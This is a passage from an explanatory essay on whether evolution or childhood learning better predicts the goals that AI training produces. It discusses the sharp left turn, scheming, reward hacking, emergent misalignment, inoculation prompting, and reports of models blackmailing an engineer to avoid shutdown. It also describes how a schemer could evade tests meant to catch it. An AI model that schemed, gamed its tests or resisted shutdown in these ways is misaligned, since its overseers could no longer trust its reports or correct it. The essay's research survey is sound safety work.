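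Contraception is also a weaker example than it looks, because people limited their families long before modern methods existed. Foragers who move from camp to camp can carry only so many small children, and some of these societies practised infanticide. Anthropologists who recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia found that 54 ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children can soon help with the work, tend to have larger families. A baby dies if nobody looks after it, so sexual desire alone was never enough to leave descendants. Adults also had to want the child, and they weighed that against other wants. People today may have small families because they are doing the same weighing in new circumstances. In one 2022 survey, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

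This makes human behaviour look less like a sudden break with the past, but it doesn't remove the gap. Spacing out births may have helped a forager raise more surviving children, but stopping at one child is much less likely to do that for a wealthy couple.

An unchanged drive can produce behaviour that nobody has seen before. The drive to breathe more or less specifies what the body does, but people have to work out how to act on fear of death and concern for others, so their behaviour changes with what they know. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people learned how diseases spread, organised vaccination across the world and eradicated smallpox without acquiring any new drive. A trained system might likewise act on an old drive in ways that its developers had never observed. People in the distant past also hated disease, so they would have understood the aim and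 probably welcomed it, which is somewhat reassuring. Whether developers would welcome an AI's new behaviour depends on which drive was behind it.

### Counting descendants

Jacob Cannell thinks what people want is irrelevant here. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he estimates that humanity has been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, so evolution did extremely well by the standard of fitness. He thinks a mind concerned only with fitness would probably have been a worse design.

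Several readers replied that selection favours variants that leave more copies than their competitors, even if the total population falls. One described a gene that slightly helps its carriers and slightly harms everyone in the species. Suppose, for example, that each individual has one parent, and let p be the share of the population with the gene. An individual without the gene leaves 1.2 − 0.5p offspring, and a carrier leaves 10% more.

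While the gene is rare, the population grows by about 20% a generation. Carriers have the same advantage as the long-legged wolves, so if the gene starts at 1%, it passes 50% in the 49th generation. By then the population has stopped growing. Selection favours the gene until everyone has it. Each individual then leaves 0.77 offspring (0.7 × 1.1), so the population shrinks by 23% a generation. Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger groups and has produced defences against some harmful genes. His critics think far more selection happens within populations than between them.

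If success means outreproducing others, people pass up many opportunities, and those with the most freedom to choose often choose small families. A reader commenting on Cannell's essay put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman. A stable population needs about 2.1, and many developed countries were already below that.

Selection may eventually correct this. Suppose two groups of equal size average 1.5 and 3 children, and their descendants keep to the same family sizes. After three generations, the second group makes up 89% of the total. In practice, children often don't follow their parents' example, and culture can change much faster than genes, so any correction would be slower and less certain. Cannell regards this kind of correction as one of several safeguards, because some people consciously want many descendants, and their genes would spread if the other drives failed. Developers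 can also correct an AI system by retraining it, provided they notice the problem and the system doesn't stop them.

Cannell also points out that nobody has found the ruins of an earlier species that became intelligent and then lost interest in reproducing. But nobody has found signs that any other species became that intelligent, so we can infer little from the lack of ruins about how many would have lost interest in reproducing.

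The size of the human population also depends on billions of people who want different things. Someone who wants no children has almost no effect on it, because other people have four. If many AI systems of similar power had slightly different goals, their departures from what people want might partly cancel out in the same way. If a single system gained control, the outcome would depend on that system's goals, even if other systems had better ones.

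### Is training alike in the respect that matters?

Premise 3 requires only a limited similarity to support the weaker conclusion. One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the underlying point without mentioning evolution. We can't tell from a good training score how a system achieves it, so we can't infer much about its behavior in new situations without studying it further. Human evolution and the maze with red doors are both examples of this.

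The stronger conclusion requires that whatever caused the gap in humans is also present in training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that it is not. Selection could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. The review compares selection to training an algorithm that then trains a neural network. It would be no surprise if that network had odd habits that were hard to predict from the outer procedure's objective. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that produces the behaviour.

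*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, arguing that it may be impossible for a genome to specify a brain that will grow up to want something as abstract as inclusive fitness, whatever its surroundings. If so, selection's failure to produce such a brain is hardly evidence about what developers can do, because they can shape the network directly. Quintin Pope adds, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to build on, whereas AI systems are exposed to human values throughout their training.

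These seem to me the most damaging objections to the stronger conclusion, because they explain the human gap by causes that training largely lacks.

However, having a concept available is not enough to make it a goal. Biologists have had the concept of inclusive fitness since 1964, and learning it has not made them want to maximise their own. As the previous section explained, a network that can represent the intended goal can also represent many others.

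Some differences may make matters worse for developers. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that empathy arose partly from a shortcut, in which a person imagines what someone else feels by using the same kind of brain that produces his own feelings. A network at the start of training has no humanlike brain to reuse, so it cannot take this shortcut. But Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for *Asterisk*, points out that when systems trained on human writing have acted against people's interests, the motives have not looked very alien. Collier's example is chatbots that flatter their users, which keeps people coming back and makes the product more profitable.

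A reader of Soares's essay observed that any successful way of giving an AI the intended goals will rely on at least one difference from human evolution. The human example therefore can't show which methods will fail unless someone also examines the differences each method relies on.

Animal breeding may be a closer comparison for a whole development team, since breeders look at the results and choose accordingly. If careful people bred an animal for both intelligence and friendliness, and checked every generation, they might keep it friendly until it was far more capable than they were. They could watch how it behaved in a pen or on a farm and give it a little more freedom each time, but they could not safely test what it would do with the power to overrule them. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about that change in circumstances, just as the argument from evolution depends on the change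 from scarce food to cheap chocolate.

### How much can one species show?

Humans are only one case, but one case is enough to show that a process which favours one result can produce a mind that wants other things, and that the mind may keep wanting them after it understands the process. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much.

How often training produces unintended goals is much harder to learn from one case. Billions of people have goals other than genetic fitness, but they share one evolutionary history, so they count as one trial. Other animals don't add trials, because none of them could have understood fitness.

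To see how much we could learn from one trial, suppose we start with no idea how often such a process produces a large gap, and treat every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the frequency is above one half is then 50%. After one trial that produces a large gap, the probability density at each frequency f is 2f, and the chance that the frequency is above one half rises to 1 − (½)², or 75%.

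That is a big change, but it carries over to AI only if evolution and training produce gaps equally often. If we give that a 10% chance, and otherwise treat humans as irrelevant, our estimate for AI training rises only from 50% to 52.5% (0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 50%). The result depends almost entirely on how similar the two processes are, and we can't learn that from the human case.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their near certainty on more than evolution. In the book, the comparison with evolution supports the claim that the link between training and what a system wants is complicated. They add that some of the complications are hard to detect or repair, and that others will appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built new systems. They write that the situation would be different if all the complications showed up early and had easy solutions. These additional claims need separate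 evidence.

The examples from evolution also don't all show unintended goals. Yudkowsky and Soares use the peacock's tail to illustrate how hard it is to predict what selection will produce. But a tail that wins mates raises the peacock's fitness, so the result is surprising but not unintended. Human taste is a clearer example of a gap between what selection favored and what people want, and it is partly predictable. *Adaptation Executors* points out that people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins don't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Anyone who knew how taste buds work could have predicted that. Developers who understood a model's drives equally well might predict its behavior in new circumstances, even if those drives were not the intended ones.

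Hanson thinks the book's reasoning would apply equally to our own descendants, whom culture and selection will also change. If we can predict almost nothing about what a mind will want later from how selection or training shaped it, we should expect our descendants to kill anyone weaker than themselves, which few people believe. One commenter on his review replies that people who enjoy life will deliberately bring up others who enjoy life, whereas random changes to an engine's design would ruin it. But AI developers also choose their changes deliberately, so the disagreement is about whether they know enough to get the result they intend. Human evolution has little bearing on that because nobody directed it.

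The size of the gap between what selection favored and what people want also matters. Most people do care about having or raising children, among many other things. An AI system might similarly care about human welfare as one aim among several, which some people would find tolerable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap to grow as the system becomes more powerful, because better technology makes it easier to satisfy a want without its original side effects. Sucralose, for example, provides sweetness without sugar's calories. Human history partly fits this expectation, but it also includes parents who have modern conveniences and still devote much of their lives to their children.

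Comparing AI training to human evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess in 2005, but researchers can now get better evidence by running experiments on trained models. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution today to estimating the casualties of a current war from the average of past wars, when there are reports from the war itself. Soares called human evolution "the one real example of intelligence being developed we have to look at". One of his readers asked whether raising a child would also count. If it does, there are billions of examples, and in each one experience directly changes the brain whose wants are in question.

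## Is learning within a lifetime a better comparison than evolution?

A girl's genes give her a brain that learns, and they determine what that brain treats as rewarding, such as sweetness, warmth and perhaps the attention of adults. They contain nothing about violins. At six she tries a violin, likes the sound and hears her teacher praise her, and her brain strengthens the habits that led to those rewards. At twenty she wants to be a violinist, and she goes on wanting it when nobody is praising her.

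Some researchers think that training an AI system is much more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. In their comparison, the engineers correspond to natural selection.

| In humans | If training is like evolution | If training is like childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing and adjusting the code |
| Genes | The network's parameters | The code, including the scoring procedure |
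| Learning during a lifetime | What the model picks up while in use | Gradient descent |
| An adult's habits and values | The model's behaviour in use | The trained network |

The choice of comparison affects what the human taste for sugar can show. In the usual account, evolution trained people where sugar was scarce, and they later encountered cheap chocolate. Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that people alive today did not learn their habits among ancient foragers. Someone who grows up with chocolate learns from eating it, so foragers and modern people are separate training runs of the same kind of learner. A forager who moved to a city at forty would be a closer match to a trained model in a new situation. Even if Pope is right, developers have reason to worry, because much the same reward circuits led to a good diet in one run and a bad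 one in the other.

### Who designs the learner?

Steven Byrnes made a detailed case for this comparison in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can learn to do almost anything a person can. Byrnes thinks its development would resemble evolution only if three conditions all held. First, an automated search would have to produce the system. Second, the search would have to do the main design work, so that the engineers wouldn't understand how the system learns or plans. Third, the finished system would have to think without further help from the search, as a person can answer a hard question without any further evolution.

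Byrnes doubted that all three would hold. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, but they did not breed aeroplanes over many generations. People also wrote the learning algorithms that AI developers use, and Byrnes gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automated search suits programs that take little computing power to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms have fairly simple principles, but a single trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each result took months, a search might gain only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust a few settings in a human design but too little to invent a new way of learning.

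Byrnes acknowledged that the argument was weakest for a system that starts work with a lot of knowledge and can also add to it unaided. He thought an automated search was unlikely to produce such a system, partly because one that already knows what is in a textbook has less need to learn from it. Language models are a mixed case because they have at least part of this combination. Gradient descent gives them their knowledge, and they can also use new information from a conversation by methods that no engineer wrote. But people still design the architecture and the training algorithm, and most of what a model knows comes from its training, as most of what an adult knows comes from experience. Byrnes wrote that he had no idea whether a system designed in the way he described would be easier to make safe.

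### What genes can specify

The comparison with childhood works best if genes leave most of a person's values to experience. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes have to do this. He imagines engineers who want an AI system to value trees. The trained network will probably contain a representation of trees, but the engineers can't know before training where it will be or what it will look like. So they can't write code ahead of time to find it and attach a reward to it.

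It is similarly hard for genes to tie a reward to a concept that the brain has to learn. Sense organs develop in predictable places, so genes can connect the tongue's sugar sensors to a reward. But the concept of death forms later, in a pattern that depends on what the person has learned. In people blind from birth, brain areas take on quite different functions, so an inherited circuit connected to one fixed place would miss the concept of a person. Yet blind people care about others. Turner concludes that the fear of death, concern for family and the wish for status must develop from simpler rewards and experience.

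Genes might get around this difficulty by encoding a rough template of a few trees and connecting the reward to whichever brain cells respond to it most strongly. A later review of Turner's essay suggests that a concept may instead become tied to a drive as the concept forms. The parts of the brain that regulate the body evolved before the cortex, which learns partly by predicting their signals, and just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the chemistry of fear. One respondent accepted that genes might have more influence than the essay allows, but asked for evidence that this influence extends to abstract concepts. Turner at first put the chance that genes can reach several interesting kinds of thought at 4%. He raised it to 30% in 2024, after researchers found a way to confine some of a network's learning to chosen parts of the network.

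Turner and Pope's "shard theory" holds that values form as rewards strengthen particular ways of thinking. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses evidence from behaviour genetics to argue that the theory gives inheritance too small a role. But values can be heritable even if inborn rewards are simple. A child who finds company unusually rewarding may grow up to value friendship more, without a gene for that value. One commenter on Miller's essay guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, whereas describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

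Even a few thousand lines have to be the right ones. An animal whose brain treats sharp teeth as a reward will learn to swim towards predators. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this problem in 1991. Their creatures inherited two small networks, one that chose movements and changed with experience, and one that stayed fixed for life and evaluated how well things were going. Their world contained food, obstacles and carnivores, but supplied no rewards. In the first generations the evaluation networks mostly rewarded bad behaviour, so learning made the creatures worse. After many generations of selection the evaluations were better, and learning then quickly produced sensible behaviour.

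Natural selection took some 540 million years and an enormous number of early deaths to give animals rewards that mostly work. This is a reason for caution, since developers of powerful AI systems can't take that long or fail that often. But natural selection solves easy problems by trial and error too, so the number of failures doesn't show how hard the problem would be for an engineer. It may be more useful to look at the drives that selection produced. Animals have separate drives for food, mates, predators and young, and some of these could not have come from experience. For example, an insect that dies before its eggs hatch never finds out whether it chose a good mate. Developers have a similar problem when an answer scores well today but causes harm months later.

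### The sharp left turn

Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. In his example, developers train a system to let certain characters remove it from a game, and it learns to do so. Later it becomes good at physics, engineering and psychology, and works out that it can achieve more if nobody switches it off. Its reasoning skills still work in these new fields because bad reasoning leads to failures it can learn from, but a system that reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal gets no such correction. Soares does not assume that the system rewrites its own code, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

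His main precedent is the leap in ability from apes to humans, who have been to the moon. Pope thinks culture caused this leap. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, and only its genes carried anything forward. If a brain changes itself twice a second, it goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, that leaves about 120,000 updates for each step of selection. Knowledge would then accumulate roughly 100,000 times as fast as before, without any sudden improvement in brains.

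Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, then use a much larger run for the next model. They don't train a learner for a billion steps, delete it, change one setting and start again. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying a car maker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can ignore those explosions, but they still have to design a safe fuel tank.

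Pope accepts that AI could advance very quickly in two other ways, if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap, and developers can study them as they happen. For example, developers could apply a new technique for making models more capable and measure whether an existing safety method still works. He expects that it usually would. He worries more about models that repeatedly refine their own training data, because he thinks a model's values come largely from its data, and such a loop could move them away from human values.

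### Was culture the cause?

Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes Pope's history. Many animals pass on more than genes. For example, young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. In two areas of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it, which looks like ample capacity for imitation. If passing on more learning was so beneficial, it is odd that no earlier species did it. Kulveit suspects that something else changed first, perhaps language or cooperation, and made learning more from others worthwhile.

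He illustrates this with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a valuable spell. Animals there could easily pass on 128 bits and lack only the right string, so there is a sudden leap when one of them stumbles on it.

A commenter replied that none of the animal channels can carry much general knowledge without symbolic language. Kulveit thinks this supports his argument, because language looks more like a new code than a bigger channel. Old telephone wires carried far more data once people attached modems to them. A better code for sharing knowledge between AI systems might arrive just as suddenly.

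Prehistory does not clearly favour either side. Another commenter says that Neanderthal stone tools hardly changed over about 500,000 years while the technology of *Homo sapiens* kept improving, which fits Pope's account. But our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming only about 12,000 years ago, in several places independently. This late acceleration could still come from accumulated culture, since people with more knowledge can feed a larger population, which then discovers more. It could equally come from later changes in the brain, which leave little trace in fossils.

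One reply to Pope disputes his conclusion that evolution provides no evidence at all about AI. If human abilities had risen gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would take this as a good sign for AI. What actually happened must therefore be some evidence of the opposite. This seems right, though the evidence may be weak. Someone who is 80% sure that Pope has found the cause of the sudden leap in human abilities, and that AI training lacks this cause, should still give the leap about a fifth of the weight it would otherwise have.

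The same critic sees less difference than Pope does between human culture and AI systems that do AI research, since in both, learners improve the training of later learners. To escape control, an inner process only has to run faster than whatever keeps it in check, not a billion times faster. When customs changed slowly, selection could limit the ones that reduced births, and communities of monks and nuns stayed small. Selection can't do this when customs change several times within one lifetime.

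### AI systems that keep what they learn

In 2023 Kulveit pointed out that if you explained something new to GPT-4, the information did not carry over to a new conversation. GPT-4 was like an animal whose discoveries are lost when it dies. Pope's claim that AI development had no such gap between what is learned and what is passed on was therefore too strong even then.

Developers now have ways to close this gap. Microsoft's *EvoLib* keeps a library of skills from AI agents' successful solutions and lessons from their mistakes. When an agent learns something, the software looks for similar entries, tries to merge them into a more general one, and updates each entry's importance. Agents also work together more. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes interest shifting from single agents to teams, in the hope that agents will delegate to one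 another and review one another's work.

Discoveries made by AI can last among people too. In an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, described in 2026 by the German science news service idw, successive generations of participants learned a task either from one another or indirectly from AI systems that had found a very good strategy. In most of the groups with AI, the strategy survived for several generations.

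How much this matters depends partly on how much learning would otherwise be lost. Suppose a company's models use ten times as much computing power in service as in training, and a library could preserve everything they learn in service as efficiently as training does. Total learning would then be 11 times what training alone produces, which is a big increase but far smaller than the factor of 100,000 in Pope's estimate. Computing power is a crude measure of discovery, though, and a short idea can be very valuable, as in Kulveit's story of the spell.

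Progress also requires more than storing ideas. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, complains that Pope concentrates on how ideas spread and says little about how people pick out the good ones and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They can do this because they have a sense of which ideas are coherent, and without it a group that saved everything would accumulate nonsense.

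In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models could not yet sort and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree. *EvoLib* attempts to do this through merging and weighting. This should be easiest where a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass tests. Law, military strategy and business have no such check. If AI systems become able to improve their own judgement in those fields too, sudden progress of the kind Soares fears becomes more plausible, whatever explains the human leap.

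### Do people want their own reward?

If training is like childhood, it is encouraging that people mostly don't pursue the signal that trained them. Cocaine acts strongly on the brain's reward system, but Byrnes says he has no wish to take any. If a button would give you the greatest possible pleasure but kill a member of your family, you would almost certainly not press it. Rewards during childhood helped make you love your family, but you care about your family for their own sake, not as a source of reward. Someone who grew up with dogs and then became immensely powerful would be unlikely to rid the world of dogs. Similarly, a model that earned high scores for honest answers might come to value honesty and have no particular interest in scores.

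Developers can't take too much comfort from this. A person who refuses to press the button fails by the standard of his brain's reward signal, but we approve because we share his values and don't care about the signal. The score in AI training, however, is the developers' attempt to express what they want. Parents who praise their daughter's violin practice in the hope that she'll become a disciplined accountant may find that she becomes a violinist instead. Developers could likewise end up with a model that cares about something that merely went along with high scores, rather than what they wanted.

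It is also unclear what counts as success. Children can hardly fail to learn human values, because whatever people learn to value is a human value. Results are mixed if success means learning the values their parents hoped for. So we can learn a lot from billions of childhoods about how values grow out of experience, but less about how reliably anyone can instil a value chosen in advance.

An AI system also won't have a child's inborn rewards. Byrnes expected in 2021 that engineers would imitate the brain's learning system and then add whatever rewards were easy to write. That would leave out the social instincts that he thinks give rise to our most cherished values. Language models may partly make up for this by learning from human writing, but a child can respond to affection without first reading about it.

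### A designer called Ev

Byrnes's 2025 essay includes a thought experiment that gives evolution's role to someone more like an engineer. A minor goddess called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to pass on as many genes as possible. She gives them a powerful learning brain but has no way to make them want genetic success as such, so she adds drives that should lead to it. Pain keeps them from injury, sweetness draws them to good food when they are hungry, and curiosity makes them explore. She tries her humans out in Africa, makes some adjustments until she is satisfied, then leaves and returns in 2025.

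All the drives still work, but people now explore imaginary worlds on a screen without leaving the house, and they take drugs to weaken the hunger that Ev carefully designed. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. If men wanted what Ev wanted, they would offer their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors, but they don't.

Byrnes also notes that an individual may not want to stimulate his own reward circuits, but over the generations people have invented things that do so more and more directly, from ice cream to social media. He worries that artificial friends will do the same to our social instincts. The example of cocaine may therefore be a poor guide to AI systems that work for a long time and keep inventing things, since they could drift toward stimulating their own reward as a society does.

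The story leaves open whether Ev should be disappointed, because Byrnes can give her any purpose that would have led to the same design. She has succeeded if she wanted a great many humans, since there are more than eight billion, but she has failed if she wanted them all to have as many children as they could. Either way she is surprised, and Byrnes thinks developers may be surprised too.

A more careful designer might have foreseen ice cream. Developers also have tools that Ev didn't use, such as ways to look inside a network, and they don't have to leave the system alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes thinks being able to supervise a system during use is a more important difference than being able to test it beforehand. He has watched people all his life and can observe his own mind, but he still can't say what humanity will be like in the distant future. Supervision could catch a surprise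 early, as long as people can follow what the system is doing.

One good argument, which Byrnes credits to the optimists, is that values can cover actions that a person or model cannot yet perform. Byrnes says that he has no idea how to make a terrible plague but is firmly against making one. A model that had learned the same attitude could apply it as soon as it acquired the skill. Byrnes remains mostly pessimistic because he doubts that such attitudes will survive when a system keeps finding new options and new ways of thinking about them. A child who has learned that stealing is wrong will apply the rule to a bicycle he has never seen before, but whether he applies it to copying a film will depend on whether he comes to see copying as stealing, a question that the people who taught him the rule may never have considered.

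## What goals do trained AI systems turn out to have?

Suppose a company trains a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs on its own. The company wants programs that work, and it scores each attempt by running tests on the code. By the end of training the agent scores very well, but its goal is not obvious.

An AI agent trained to write software may aim to produce working programs, as the company training it intended. It may instead aim at something that usually went along with a high score in training, such as passing whatever tests it can find, or at the score itself. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* describes both unintended outcomes, and adds that a system may come to seek knowledge, power or resources because they are useful for so many tasks. Or the agent may have no stable goal. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a February 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the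 Claude models, raises the possibility that AI systems will fail by taking "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal".

If every test is right, an agent with any of the first three goals will write correct code. Unusual tasks can separate them.

| What the agent aims at | One test demands a wrong answer | The same, but a person will score the work |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | Writes correct code and reports the faulty test | Writes correct code and reports the faulty test |
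| Passing tests | Makes the code give the wrong answer | Makes the code give the wrong answer |
| A high score | Makes the code give the wrong answer | Writes whatever that person will rate highly |
| Nothing stable | Varies from one attempt to the next | Varies from one attempt to the next |

### Selection inside a training run

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a way to work out which goals AI systems are likely to have. They describe an AI system as containing many patterns of computation that affect its behaviour. In a robot, one pattern might make the arm reach out whenever rubbish appears in the middle of the camera's view. If reaching out earns a high score, reinforcement learning strengthens that pattern. They define a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions the system expects to bring about a particular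 outcome. They use the term to predict behaviour and make no claim about the system's internal structure.

Mallen and Shlegeris's main principle is that a trained system is more likely to have a motivation if that motivation causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. The likelihood also depends on the system's starting point, because pre-training makes some motivations more available than others. They compare this to Bayesian updating, in which a conclusion depends on both the starting probabilities and the evidence.

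Suppose one in ten of the coding agent's tasks has a faulty test. The aim of writing correct code then scores 0.9 on average, while the aims of passing tests and of getting a high score both score 1. Suppose also that these three aims start with 97%, 2% and 1% of the influence on the agent's behaviour. If each round of training multiplies each aim's share by its average score and then rescales the shares to total 100%, as in the wolf example, the share of the aim of writing correct code falls below half in the 33rd round and is below 0.1% by the 100th. If only one task in a hundred has a faulty test, that aim still has 92% after 100 rounds.

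Throughout, passing tests remains exactly twice as influential as getting a high score. Training can't separate these two aims because they lead to the same behaviour, so the result depends on their starting shares. An aim that starts at zero stays at zero. Similarly, Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without certain reward hacks because the models never happened to try them.

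In a simplified picture of training with a flawed score, three kinds of motivation would lead a system to score as high as possible. The system might want the score, or something closely tied to it, such as its own continued influence. It might want something in the distant future, such as a world full of paperclips, and behave well in training because it has to stay in use to bring that about. Researchers call this scheming. Or it might have a collection of narrow aims, perhaps one for each kind of task, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

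These systems would act alike in training but could act very differently afterwards. A patchwork might carry on much as before, while a schemer would probably try to gain power. Developers could test a system by openly offering it a high score for doing something harmful. A system that wants the score will accept, but a schemer has a reason to refuse, since accepting might stop its developers from releasing it. So this test could remove the systems that want the score but miss competent schemers.

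Training may also change a system's beliefs without changing its goals. If an agent loses points for refusing to fake an answer, it may conclude that its developers want faked answers. It might stop faking as soon as someone convinced it that they don't, whereas an agent that wanted the points would keep faking.

The main weakness of this account is that it allows so many different motivations. An agent that wants points, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent with a bundle of habits can all do equally well in training, so hardly any single experiment could refute it. It also leaves out what happens when a system thinks about its own goals. A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that such reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. The account is still useful as a list of possible motivations for experiments to narrow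 down.

### From a coin to wider misconduct

The best-known early experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. This is a very clear case of goal misgeneralisation because the program still handled the obstacles skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal.

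Researchers trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model unexpectedly became broadly misaligned, acting against what its developers and users would want even in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Training on secure code did not have this effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the experiment, Owain Evans explains that the model still refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

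In that experiment, the researchers deliberately taught the bad behaviour. Models can also learn reward hacking unintentionally in training, so it is more worrying if reward hacking leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), models that had learned to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tests.

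*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent version of this experiment, with four or five reinforcement learning runs in each condition. Reward hacking again increased misalignment, and training on more robust tasks reduced it. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* reports another attempt, using openly available models and tools. Some broader misconduct appeared there too, and the amount depended on the setting.

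But learning to cheat doesn't always lead to broader misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat, carried the habit over to tasks with a different structure, and sought reward more than they had before. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet neither model showed the egregious misconduct seen in the earlier experiments. Similarly, according to a comment on the paper, OpenAI found no case in which one of its own models took on a villainous persona while doing something wrong. The experiments differ in their models, their tasks and what the models had learned beforehand, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results.

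Low rates of misconduct are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports on models trained on harmless preferences. The models answered each of eight open-ended questions 150 times, and another model judged the answers. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of the 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. A rate of about 5% may therefore show only that training disturbed the model, not that it learned a bad motive.

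Developers also cannot rely on how training data looks. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can appear harmless and still make a small research model misaligned.

### When the instructions ask for cheating

Evans says that the wider misconduct in the insecure-code experiment almost entirely disappeared when the researchers reworded the requests to ask for insecure code and give a reason.

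Developers can use the same idea against reward hacking, with a technique called inoculation prompting. They tell the model to exploit the tests during training, then leave out this instruction when they deploy it. In a 2025 experiment from Anthropic, a model trained on examples of cheating did not learn to cheat if the instructions in those examples asked for cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that the technique also reduced the wider misconduct that followed reward hacking.

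A plausible explanation is that the instruction changes what cheating implies about the model's character, since cheating against someone's wishes is dishonest but cheating on request is obedient. Training strengthens whatever in the network leads to the rewarded act, and under the new instruction, obedience leads to cheating. Mallen and Shlegeris's account can also accommodate this result. If the instructions ask for what the score rewards, following them earns the highest score, so the intended motivation is no longer at a disadvantage.

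Teaching the model different beliefs beforehand was less successful. *Shallow Beliefs* describes training on artificial documents meant to override an association the model already had. The model's answers suggested that it believed the documents, but reward hacking still made it misbehave elsewhere. Documents that taught a new association could change the outcome. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that the same false fact made a model less misaligned when the training text described a world in which the fact was true than when it did not, although the researchers could see no difference in harmful content between the two sets of text.

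Inoculation can also backfire. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of reward hacking with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it had before. They then trained a model on a mixture in which only a fifth of the examples involved cheating and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary instruction. The rate rose to 16% under the instruction to care only about grading, but stayed the same under the ordinary instruction.

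The proposed explanation resembles the way people identify an allergy. Someone who gets a rash whenever he eats strawberries and cream may blame the cream, but if he then eats cream alone and stays well, he will blame the strawberries. Similarly, when every example contained both a coding task and the special instruction, the model had no particular reason to connect misconduct with the instruction. The clean examples gave it a reason by showing coding tasks without the instruction or the misconduct.

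### Stories and reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined Anthropic's own models and attributed most of the problem to a gap in safety training, rather than to training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When a model had to act on its own, using software tools, it fell back on what it had absorbed in pre-training, which probably included science fiction about disobedient machines. In one scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

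The researchers then compared ways of filling the gap. They measured how often a model chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and the rate averaged 22%. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered the average only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and why it was resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted in both sets of examples, so the further drop must have come from its discussion of its values and reasons.

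Other useful examples looked much less like the test. In these, a user describes his own ethical dilemma, and the model gives him careful advice. About 85 million tokens (word fragments) of examples in which the model resists temptation had brought the rate to about 1%, and three million tokens of this advice worked as well. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

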